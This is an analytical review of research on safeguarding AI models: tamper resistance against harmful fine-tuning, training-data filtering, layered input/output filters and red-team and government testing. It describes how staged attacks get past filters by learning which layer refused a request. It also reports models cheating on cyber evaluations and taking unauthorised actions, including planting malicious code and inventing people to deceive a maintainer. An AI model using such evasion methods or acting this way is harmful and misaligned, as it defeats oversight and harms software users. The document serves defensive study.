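At least one attack raised the average StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on every model, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. One of these defences was ReFAT, an earlier method that, like ART, simulates the removal of refusals during training. TAR lowered the score under the worst attack by 0.12, more than most of the other defences, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from not following the required answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

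The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three models. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two. They did not test SEAM, but they did test SDD, which also aims to make harmful training degrade the model's answers. With SDD, the score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two models already trained as assistants.

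The defences did better when *TamperBench* restricted the attacker to 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. With settings tuned for this attack, a defence called Booster lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A company that sells fine-tuning could impose such restrictions on its customers, so these methods may be more useful for fine-tuning services than for models that anyone can download. Against full-strength fine-tuning, no tuned defence kept the score below 0.82.

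*TamperTest* (2026) instead measures safety and ability throughout the fine-tuning run. Two models can end up equally harmful after 1,000 steps even if one model's safeguards failed after ten steps and the other's after 900. Measuring only at the start and end would miss this difference in how much fine-tuning the attacker needs.

Both benchmarks focus on fine-tuning, so a good result on them would not have revealed SEAM's weakness. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this is an incomplete test of open-weight models, because people who run them can manipulate prompts or the model's internal activity with much less effort. It tests three models without training them further, including a small Llama with a self-destructive defence.

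### Leaving the material out of training

Prefilling and refusal-direction removal work only if the model has learned something harmful. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the text first.

Their filter first searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. If a document contained at least two, a small classifier determined whether to remove it. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so the whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

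The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times better than the post-training methods they tested. They found no loss of unrelated abilities. A model that never saw the material, unlike an unlearned model, has no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to revive.

An attack of ten thousand steps can be cheap. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the attack cost about $200. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the number used to train the model. An attack's total cost is the cost per step multiplied by the number of steps needed. Larger models cost more per step, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size.

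The models were also less capable than many that people can already download. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it answered 50% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 70% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A more capable model might learn the missing material from fewer examples or infer some of it from related science. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot protect an existing model. It is best suited to preventing harms that depend on specialised knowledge, and would do less to prevent harassment or simple fraud, which require only ordinary knowledge.

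A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt, for example from a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining filtering with circuit breaking (which Che and colleagues tested as Representation Rerouting) gave some protection against this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with relevant documents.

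## Filters around the model

A company that keeps its model's weights private can filter both the model's inputs and its outputs. An attacker then has to get past the input filter, the model's refusal training and the output filter.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, describe the two filters with a simple rule. For a request q and the model's answer m(q), the service returns the answer only if:

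f_in(q) < t_in and f_out(m(q)) < t_out

Each f is a filter's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how harmful the text is, and each t is a threshold that the company sets. Lowering a threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. A filter's success against attacks is therefore hard to judge without knowing the share of harmless requests it refuses.

### What a refusal reveals

An attacker may learn more from a refusal than that the attempt failed. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access to the layers:

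| Access | What the attacker can find out | How this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | How each layer responds on its own | The company sells its filter as a separate moderation service, or publishes a close relative of it |
| Semi-separable | Which layer blocked a request | Refusal messages or response times differ between layers |
| Inseparable | Only that the system gave no answer | All refusals look alike and take equally long |

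Suppose one in 1,000 variations of a prompt gets past each layer, and the three layers work independently. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed would need about a billion tries to find a variation that passes all three. If the attacker can see which layer blocked an attempt and solve each one separately, about 3,000 tries would be enough. Real layers are less independent, and text that gets past one can make the attack fail at another, but the example shows why knowing which layer blocked an attempt helps an attacker.

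In 2025, the API for Claude Opus 4 showed which layer had blocked a request. GPT-5's API did not, but McKenzie and colleagues found that an attacker could work it out from the service's behavior over several requests.

### Six filters around the same model

The researchers compared six filters around Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, with its reasoning switched off. Four were trained as filters. The other two were ordinary chat models, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, given instructions and a few examples of how to judge dangerous text.

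The thresholds were set so that each system refused 15% of a collection of harmless requests, some chosen because models often refuse them by mistake. This refusal rate is impractically high for most services, so the comparison favoured the defender.

The attacks needed only chat access. One rephrased requests using persuasion techniques, another reworded them and placed them inside an ordinary-looking task, and the third made random changes to the text. A request counted as a success if any try obtained an answer with the highest possible StrongREJECT score. These are the attack success rates on ClearHarm, the collection of weapons requests that Struppek and colleagues also used:

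| Filter | Persuasion, 40 tries | Rewording, 200 tries | Random changes, 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 with instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 with instructions | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 100% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 28% | 4% |

A tester who tried only random changes would have concluded that all six filters were nearly perfect. The filters' ranking also depended on the attack. WildGuard did better than both versions of Llama Guard against persuasion but stopped none of the rewording attacks. Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor against persuasion but better against rewording.

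Success rates also depended on which requests were tested. On StrongREJECT, which covers a wider range of harms, persuasion succeeded 12% of the time against the Gemma 2 filter. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that many of those requests also have legitimate uses, so a persuasive version can look innocent. Rewording, which had always worked against WildGuard on ClearHarm, succeeded only 4% of the time on StrongREJECT.

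ShieldGemma is a fine-tuned version of the same model that the Gemma 2 filter uses, so in this test a page of instructions worked better than specialised training. The instructions may have suited ClearHarm unusually well, because they had the filter judge whether the text would help someone cause harm, and ClearHarm's designers chose its requests by a similar criterion.

### An attack on one layer at a time

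The 0% results came from attacks that were not designed to get past the filters. McKenzie and colleagues then built STACK, a staged attack that targets each layer in turn and combines the results. The attacker has only chat access but can tell which layer blocked each attempt. STACK succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests against the Gemma 2 filter.

That was the best of four finished versions, which varied in effectiveness. Computing for all four cost about $1,000, not counting the considerable expense of earlier trials. The success rate stayed above 30% on other models and on StrongREJECT.

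The filters still gave some protection. Without them, persuasion alone had succeeded on 99% of requests. The extra text that STACK needed to get past the filters made the model less likely to give a useful answer.

The researchers also tested what an attacker could do without knowing which layer blocked a request. They developed an attack on a substitute system with simpler filters based on Qwen3, then used it against the Gemma 2 system. It succeeded on 33% of requests and cost about $30 in computing. An attacker could do most of the work in private and send the real service only 40 tries per request, so the provider would have fewer suspicious queries to notice.

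The 33% comes from a slightly easier test than that description implies. To save time, the researchers chose the best versions by checking them against the target's filters individually, which a real attacker in this position could not do. They expect this attack to fail against an output filter that checks an answer while the model is still writing it.

The researchers also had some success against commercial systems. A different attack based on the same idea got Claude Opus 4 to give harmful answers to 79 of 100 questions about biological weapons, and to all 100 when a language model could rephrase the questions. The researchers also found weaknesses in GPT-5's safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed some of the problems after the researchers reported them.

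### What a service should keep to itself

McKenzie and colleagues advise companies to make all refusals look similar, for example by having the main model write the refusal when a filter blocks a request. Response times can also reveal which layer blocked a request, so they suggest running every request through all the layers, even if the first one flags it. This would use more computing power on requests the service will refuse anyway.

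A company can make substitute systems less useful by not publishing its filters or closely related ones, and by not offering them as separate services. It can also train the filters on private data or start from a model that outsiders do not have. The researchers consider attacks that use substitute systems harder to prevent than attacks that rely on different refusal messages.

Hiding the source of a refusal makes the service harder for honest users to understand. Anthropic chose to notify Claude Fable 5 users when a filter blocks a request, and an older model answers instead, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. A programmer can then see why answer quality has changed, but an attacker also learns that a filter blocked the request.

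### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters are the best-documented commercial example. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were trained on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The company can cover a new danger by changing the list and generating new conversations from it. The output filter checks the answer at every token and can stop it partway through.

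Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports, and they may have overstated their hours.

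Participants knew more than an ordinary attacker would. Anthropic described the system's design to them and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers contained at least half as much relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards. They could then try once more.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level of detail, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report answered more than five questions. The most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

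Even some of these partial successes may have been less harmful than they looked. In many of the best reports, participants had exploited the judge more than the filters. They made a question so innocent that the answer was of little use for a weapon, or obtained very long answers that earned points through their length.

One report appeared to contain answers to everything, but only because a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had correctly flagged the answer as harmful. Testing the filter by itself would have missed the fault.

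The prototype's main weakness was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. No company could run a service that refused so many requests, so the thousands of hours of testing provide little evidence about the robustness of filters that customers would accept.

Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons and based on a smaller model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, although the increase was larger for chemistry questions. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The success rate of a set of automated attacks fell from 86% to under 5%, and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the lower figure as 4.4%.

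The two sets of results come from different versions, which is easy to miss. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused 44% of traffic, while the researchers used automated attacks to test the version with the low refusal rate.

They also tried to measure what each layer contributed, using a sample of participants' prompts to the prototype. These prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on one with refusal training. Adding the input filter lowered the rate to 2%, and adding the output filter lowered it to 0.5%. Refusal training contributed little here, but the participants had written their prompts for the filtered system, and someone who faced only refusal training would have chosen different attacks.

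### Cheaper filters that see the whole conversation

The first output filter read the answer without the question, so it could miss an answer whose harmful meaning was clear only in context. Attackers could also scatter a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) found that two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because a future attack might reduce accuracy even less.

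They replaced the separate filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This took 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to avoid running it on every conversation. In the final version, a probe like Zhang and colleagues' reads the main model's internal activity. The service has already computed this activity, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the system combines the two scores.

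Participants again looked for ways to make the model answer weapons questions, this time a set of eight. In the table, an attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards.

| System | Computing cost, compared with older design | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Ordinary traffic refused |
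|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger filter | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because participants sent the final system far fewer queries. They found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older design's rate, they would be expected to find about 3.7 in 198,000 queries. If vulnerabilities turn up at random at that rate, there is about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system may well be more robust, but one vulnerability is too few to be confident. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed some of the questions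 and rewards between tests.

Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and nobody found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions in at least half the usual detail. Cunningham and colleagues compare the system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the older design in their comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of that difference.

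The reward programme also missed some capable attackers. Its participants found no attack that made the system with a small and a larger filter answer every question. Experts outside the programme did, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Automated attacks and an independent comparison

The UK's AISI then showed that an automated attack could succeed with very little information. In AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the attacker sees only whether the filter has blocked a request. The attack targets the filter, and the researchers used a simple existing jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals. They scored answers to unseen questions about biological misuse by how many specific technical details they contained:

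| Target | Average score | Best of 50 tries per question | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% | 660,000 | $330 |
| Constitutional Classifiers, with better prompting of the model | 68% | 80.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5's input filter | 75.6% | 94.3% | 800,000 | $210 |

Without the attack, the average score against Constitutional Classifiers was zero. AISI notes that people had previously spent over 3,700 hours attacking these filters and had fully succeeded once. Hours of human attacks are therefore a poor measure of a filter's resistance to a program that can send hundreds of thousands of queries.

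The low price excludes the months AISI spent developing the method. The companies had also agreed not to ban AISI's accounts, whereas an ordinary customer would probably be banned after repeated blocked requests. AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a better filter that judges each conversation separately may not be enough. Both companies have since added measures against this attack.

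*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by FAR.AI on July 29, 2026, is the latest independent comparison. It tested four commercial models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI had previously tested versions of Anthropic's filters for Anthropic, as had the US and UK government institutes.

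Filters that stop attackers from gaining reliable, general access can still miss a narrower attack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that testers spent thousands of hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. But researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify some software vulnerabilities, and the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access. Anthropic argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too.

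The suspension ended after about two weeks. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, according to The Decoder, blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flagged harmless programming requests more often, and users had already complained that Fable 5 refused too much.

### The same model without its filters

All these results describe a service rather than the base model alone. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a base model, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions to approved organisations. FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 therefore cannot show how Mythos 5 would respond to the same attacks.

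Persuasion succeeded on 99% of ClearHarm requests to the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, but on none when the Gemma 2 filter was in place. The model itself was the same in both tests, and anyone who downloads it gets it without the filter. Like Zhang and colleagues' checks, Anthropic's probe would give no protection if someone obtained Claude's weights.

In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). OpenAI's filters might have stopped a customer from attempting the same attack.

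## What laboratories and government institutes tested

Official reports often contain both tests of a model's safeguards and tests of its abilities with the safeguards switched off. A result from one kind of test is weak evidence about what the other kind measures. OpenAI ran a detailed test without safeguards in 2025, before it released the weights of its GPT-OSS models.

### Fine-tuning GPT-OSS before release

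Developers had often estimated the risk of an open-weight release by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticise this practice and cite Meta's report on Llama 3 as an example. Refusal rates measured on the released model don't show how it behaves after someone fine-tunes it.

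Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the company's own GPT-OSS-120B for harmful use. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, enough to train an existing model much further but not to build a comparable one from scratch.

The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while its general abilities stayed about the same. For biology, they also trained the model to search the web and solve problems in the subject. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles that require exploiting a flaw to find a hidden string.

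A model's refusal rate can reveal little about how it will perform after fine-tuning. On one biology test, which requires written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score about 20%. The released GPT-OSS scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model.

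| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers on creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

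SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. The paper's summary that GPT-OSS "underperforms" o3 therefore fits OpenAI's own tests better than SecureBio's. Even after targeted training, the model was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

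Fine-tuning GPT-OSS hardly improved its hacking. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Neither GPT-OSS nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals could not help because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

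An attacker could also make more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that GPT-OSS would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. That might be practical for someone searching open-source code in private, but many failed attempts on a live system would attract attention.

OpenAI had also reduced the biology in the model's original training data, cutting several datasets roughly in half. This made no obvious difference, as the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without that reduction. O'Brien and colleagues had much more success with filtering, but they tried to remove dangerous material altogether. Half of a dataset may still be enough for a model to learn the subject.

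### The argument for releasing GPT-OSS

Two comparisons with other models supported releasing GPT-OSS. The fine-tuned version was no more capable overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Attackers could also already download models that were nearly as capable as the fine-tuned version. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible. They say these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

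This argument assumes that attackers can remove the refusals, so later attacks that remove them do not undermine it. Struppek and colleagues found at least one prefill that worked on every request to GPT-OSS-120B, but OpenAI had already tested a version of the model that refused almost nothing.

When OpenAI compared its model with other open-weight models, it did not fine-tune the others for harm or give them the same tools. A determined attacker could probably have got more out of those models than the test did, which strengthens the case for releasing OpenAI's model.

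The estimate of what GPT-OSS could do is less certain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by adding back the biology material that had been filtered out. Better tools may also appear after a release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. The result is the best that one skilled team achieved in 2025, so it is a lower bound on the worst case.

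Comparing each release with existing models can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If ten developers each released a model three points better than the last, no single release would look important, but the total gain would be 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well. The o3 comparison also became outdated quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High, so knowing that a model is no more capable than OpenAI's best closed model would no longer be reassuring.

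### Claude Mythos 5 with and without filters

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of one model. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off to find out what the underlying model could do. One test, ExploitBench, measures progress through 16 stages towards a working attack on the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 stages, compared with 5.56 for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

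The UK's AISI also tested early versions of Mythos 5. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts but failed to take over a simulated industrial control system. AISI judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks if it already had access to them.

These results show what an attacker would gain by defeating Fable 5's filters. According to the same system card, the filters themselves flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, but after an average of 27 turns, so the model could often work for some time before they acted. The benchmark's purpose is also obvious, so the 99% detection rate applies to open attempts to build an attack. A person who disguised the task might be detected less often.

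A blocked attacker can usually still use Opus 4.8, which answers in Fable 5's place, subject to its own safeguards.

Anthropic relied on separate tests by AISI, bug bounty participants and its own staff for evidence on disguised attacks. It concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the US government and AISI were among the testers who found no universal jailbreak before launch.

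These findings may not carry over to the next model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that it has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it permits some work on vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 5 could therefore allow a request that counted as a successful attack on Fable 5.

### Capability tests of other models

Government institutes can test open-weight models without the developer's help. UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. UK AISI reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability. This comparison helps in judging how much the model could help an attacker, but it does not measure how well the model refuses harmful requests or resists fine-tuning.

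High scores on these tests can also be misleading. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In their earlier tests of GPT-OSS, Wallace and colleagues tried to prevent this by blocking websites that contained solutions, and they saw no cheating.

AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra measured what the model does on its own initiative, not how well its safeguards stop a malicious user. In simulations, the model attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

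### What AISI and CAISI received from OpenAI and Anthropic

Inside information makes a safeguard easier to test. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work by both institutes on Constitutional Classifiers, the company's filters against weapons requests.

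| What the testers received | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not yet in public use | Yes | Yes |
| A model that does not refuse | Yes | Yes |
| Versions with some or all safeguards off | Yes | Yes |
| Internal rules on forbidden content | Yes | Yes |
| Live information from the filters | The written reasoning of the safety monitor | The filters' scores |
| Exemption from account bans | Yes | Not stated |

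Neither company lists the model's weights or source code among the things it provided.

A filter score, much like a log-probability, shows a tester whether a small change to a blocked prompt has brought it closer to getting through. Testers can first develop an attack on the versions without safeguards, then adapt it to one layer of protection at a time.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described faults in the product's configuration that let harmful inputs or outputs bypass moderation. A test of the filter alone would have missed these faults. At Anthropic, government testers found several universal jailbreaks. One led the company to restructure its safeguards because a narrow fix would have left similar attacks possible.

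AISI thought OpenAI's safeguards had become much stronger by the end. Universal attacks were still possible, but finding one took sophisticated methods and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finding one. This is plausible for someone with one account, but AISI's testers were exempt from bans, so the work did not measure how quickly OpenAI would have banned them or whether they could have continued with new accounts.

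Both descriptions come from the companies whose products AISI and CAISI tested. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, confirms that the work led to concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' posts for details.

In its other test for OpenAI, CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent's users. Its experts combined two ordinary software flaws with instructions that hijacked the agent. About half the time, this let them control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The user was the victim, as with the planted documents in Pelrine and colleagues' experiments, so the test did not measure how well the agent refuses harmful requests.

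### How long the testers had

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that no outside evaluator had more than three weeks of continuous access to GPT-5 before its release. OpenAI describes AISI's work as running from May to August 2025. Both can be true because AISI spent those months on a series of prototypes and products, including ChatGPT Agent. A tester who sees several versions of the same safeguards can learn more about them than one who sees only the final model.

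Skilled testers may need much less time. AISI later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, after about six hours of testing according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks where the model acted over several turns. AISI's favourable view of OpenAI's earlier progress concerned biology, so this result does not contradict it.

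It may be more useful to compare systems by how much effort their safeguards take to break than by whether anyone can break them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail test would not have distinguished them. But for two models released six months apart, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* describes an older AISI test in which publicly available jailbreaks defeated an Anthropic model's safeguards in most cases.

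### GPT-6 Astra's private testers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests at several access levels. Without the filters, Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of jailbreaks on high-risk biology and 91.5% on cybersecurity. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8% and 59.0%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI had chosen prompts designed to beat its earlier models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

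Four private companies then attacked the model with its safeguards on. A special interface showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, the information that McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack depends on. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to get the model to do a range of forbidden things, so one that worked on only a single narrow task might not have counted. OpenAI also considered how much the jailbreak reduced the model's abilities. The system card gives no total for the hours these companies spent, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

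OpenAI's own testers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company added protections against them. These testers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, and they had far more computing power than the outside companies. One part of their automated search used about 200,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor or its equivalent. The difference between the two groups' results could therefore come from better access, more computing power or different criteria.

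In SecureBio's test of biology requests, Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. In OpenAI's own test of severe biology requests, 99.8% of Astra's answers were safe, even without the filters. The two tests used different requests, and OpenAI counted safe answers while SecureBio counted refusals. A harmless partial answer could therefore count as safe in OpenAI's test but not as a refusal in SecureBio's.

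The results also depend on who the customer is. OpenAI gives approved security professionals a less restricted service called Daybreak Blue. When asked to demonstrate a vulnerability with a working attack, Astra completed 2.4% of requests under the standard safeguards and 92% through Daybreak Blue. A tester who failed to break the standard service would learn little about what someone could do with a stolen Daybreak Blue account.

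### Comparing the tests

| System and testers | Access | Finding | What it supports | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Capability, with safeguards removed* | | | | |
| GPT-OSS-120B, by OpenAI | Full weights and a large training budget | About as capable as o3 or less; close to the best open-weight models | The release added little to what attackers had in 2025 | Better tools, more data and later methods |
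| Claude Mythos 5, by Anthropic and AISI | Safeguards off | Able to attack small, weakly defended networks | An attacker would gain a lot by beating Fable 5's filters | How hard the filters are to beat |
| *Safeguards* | | | | |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, by AISI | Prototypes, monitor reasoning, a model without refusals, no bans | More than a dozen vulnerability reports; universal attacks became harder to find | The safeguards improved | How soon a ban would stop an attacker |
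| Constitutional Classifiers, by AISI and CAISI | Filter scores, design details, versions with and without safeguards | Several universal jailbreaks | Early versions had serious weaknesses | Whether outsiders could find the same attacks |
| GPT-5.5, by AISI | Not stated in the press reports | A universal jailbreak in about six hours | Experts could defeat the cybersecurity safeguards quickly | How long less skilled attackers would need |
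| GPT-6 Astra, by four private companies | Test interface showing which stage blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | Broad attacks are hard to find, even with some inside information | Narrow attacks and Daybreak Blue |

In its capability test, OpenAI found that GPT-OSS added little even without refusals, so it could release the weights. Anthropic found Mythos 5 capable enough in its own test that it restricted the unfiltered version to approved organisations, which makes the strength of Fable 5's filters much more important.

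### The case for and against deeper access

Details of a filter could help an attacker, so OpenAI leaves some of them out of its public reports. The risk is smaller when developers share them with a government institute that has experience handling secrets.

Giving testers a model without safeguards can also be dangerous. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes an AISI experiment with internet access switched on and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In ten of 122 runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One model tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. The incident strongly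 supports using sealed test environments, but gives less reason to withhold the model from testers who have them.

OpenAI also objects that real attackers would not have the monitor's reasoning or an exemption from bans, so some of AISI's attacks would be much harder for them to find. This matters when estimating the risk from ordinary users, but the attacks are still relevant because once someone has found one, another person may be able to use it without the same access. Inside information is also not always necessary, since AISI's later attack on Constitutional Classifiers required knowing only whether the filter had blocked each request.

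UK AISI says it needed in-depth access, including private tools and details of the safeguards, to do its work. Anthropic agrees that deeper access helped testers find more sophisticated weaknesses. Both have an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, but their explanation is convincing, because a tester with three weeks and no inside information could spend most of that time finding out which layer had blocked each attempt.

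A company could address the realism objection by testing in two stages. Testers would first use everything available to find weaknesses. A separate team would then try to find and use similar attacks through ordinary accounts, with bans in force, while the company recorded the cost and the number of accounts lost. The first stage would help developers fix the safeguards, and the second would give a better estimate of how much protection they provide against the public.

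Neither stage would include the fine-tuning tests that Che and colleagues recommend for closed models. The developer would have to run those tests itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-OSS, or give outsiders a secure way to change the weights.

Outside testers also depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU's AI Act did not specify minimum conditions for outside access, and that UK and US policies did not require any. The EU's later Code of Practice calls only for "appropriate" access. The agreements that gave AISI and CAISI detailed access in 2025 were voluntary, and in 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing.
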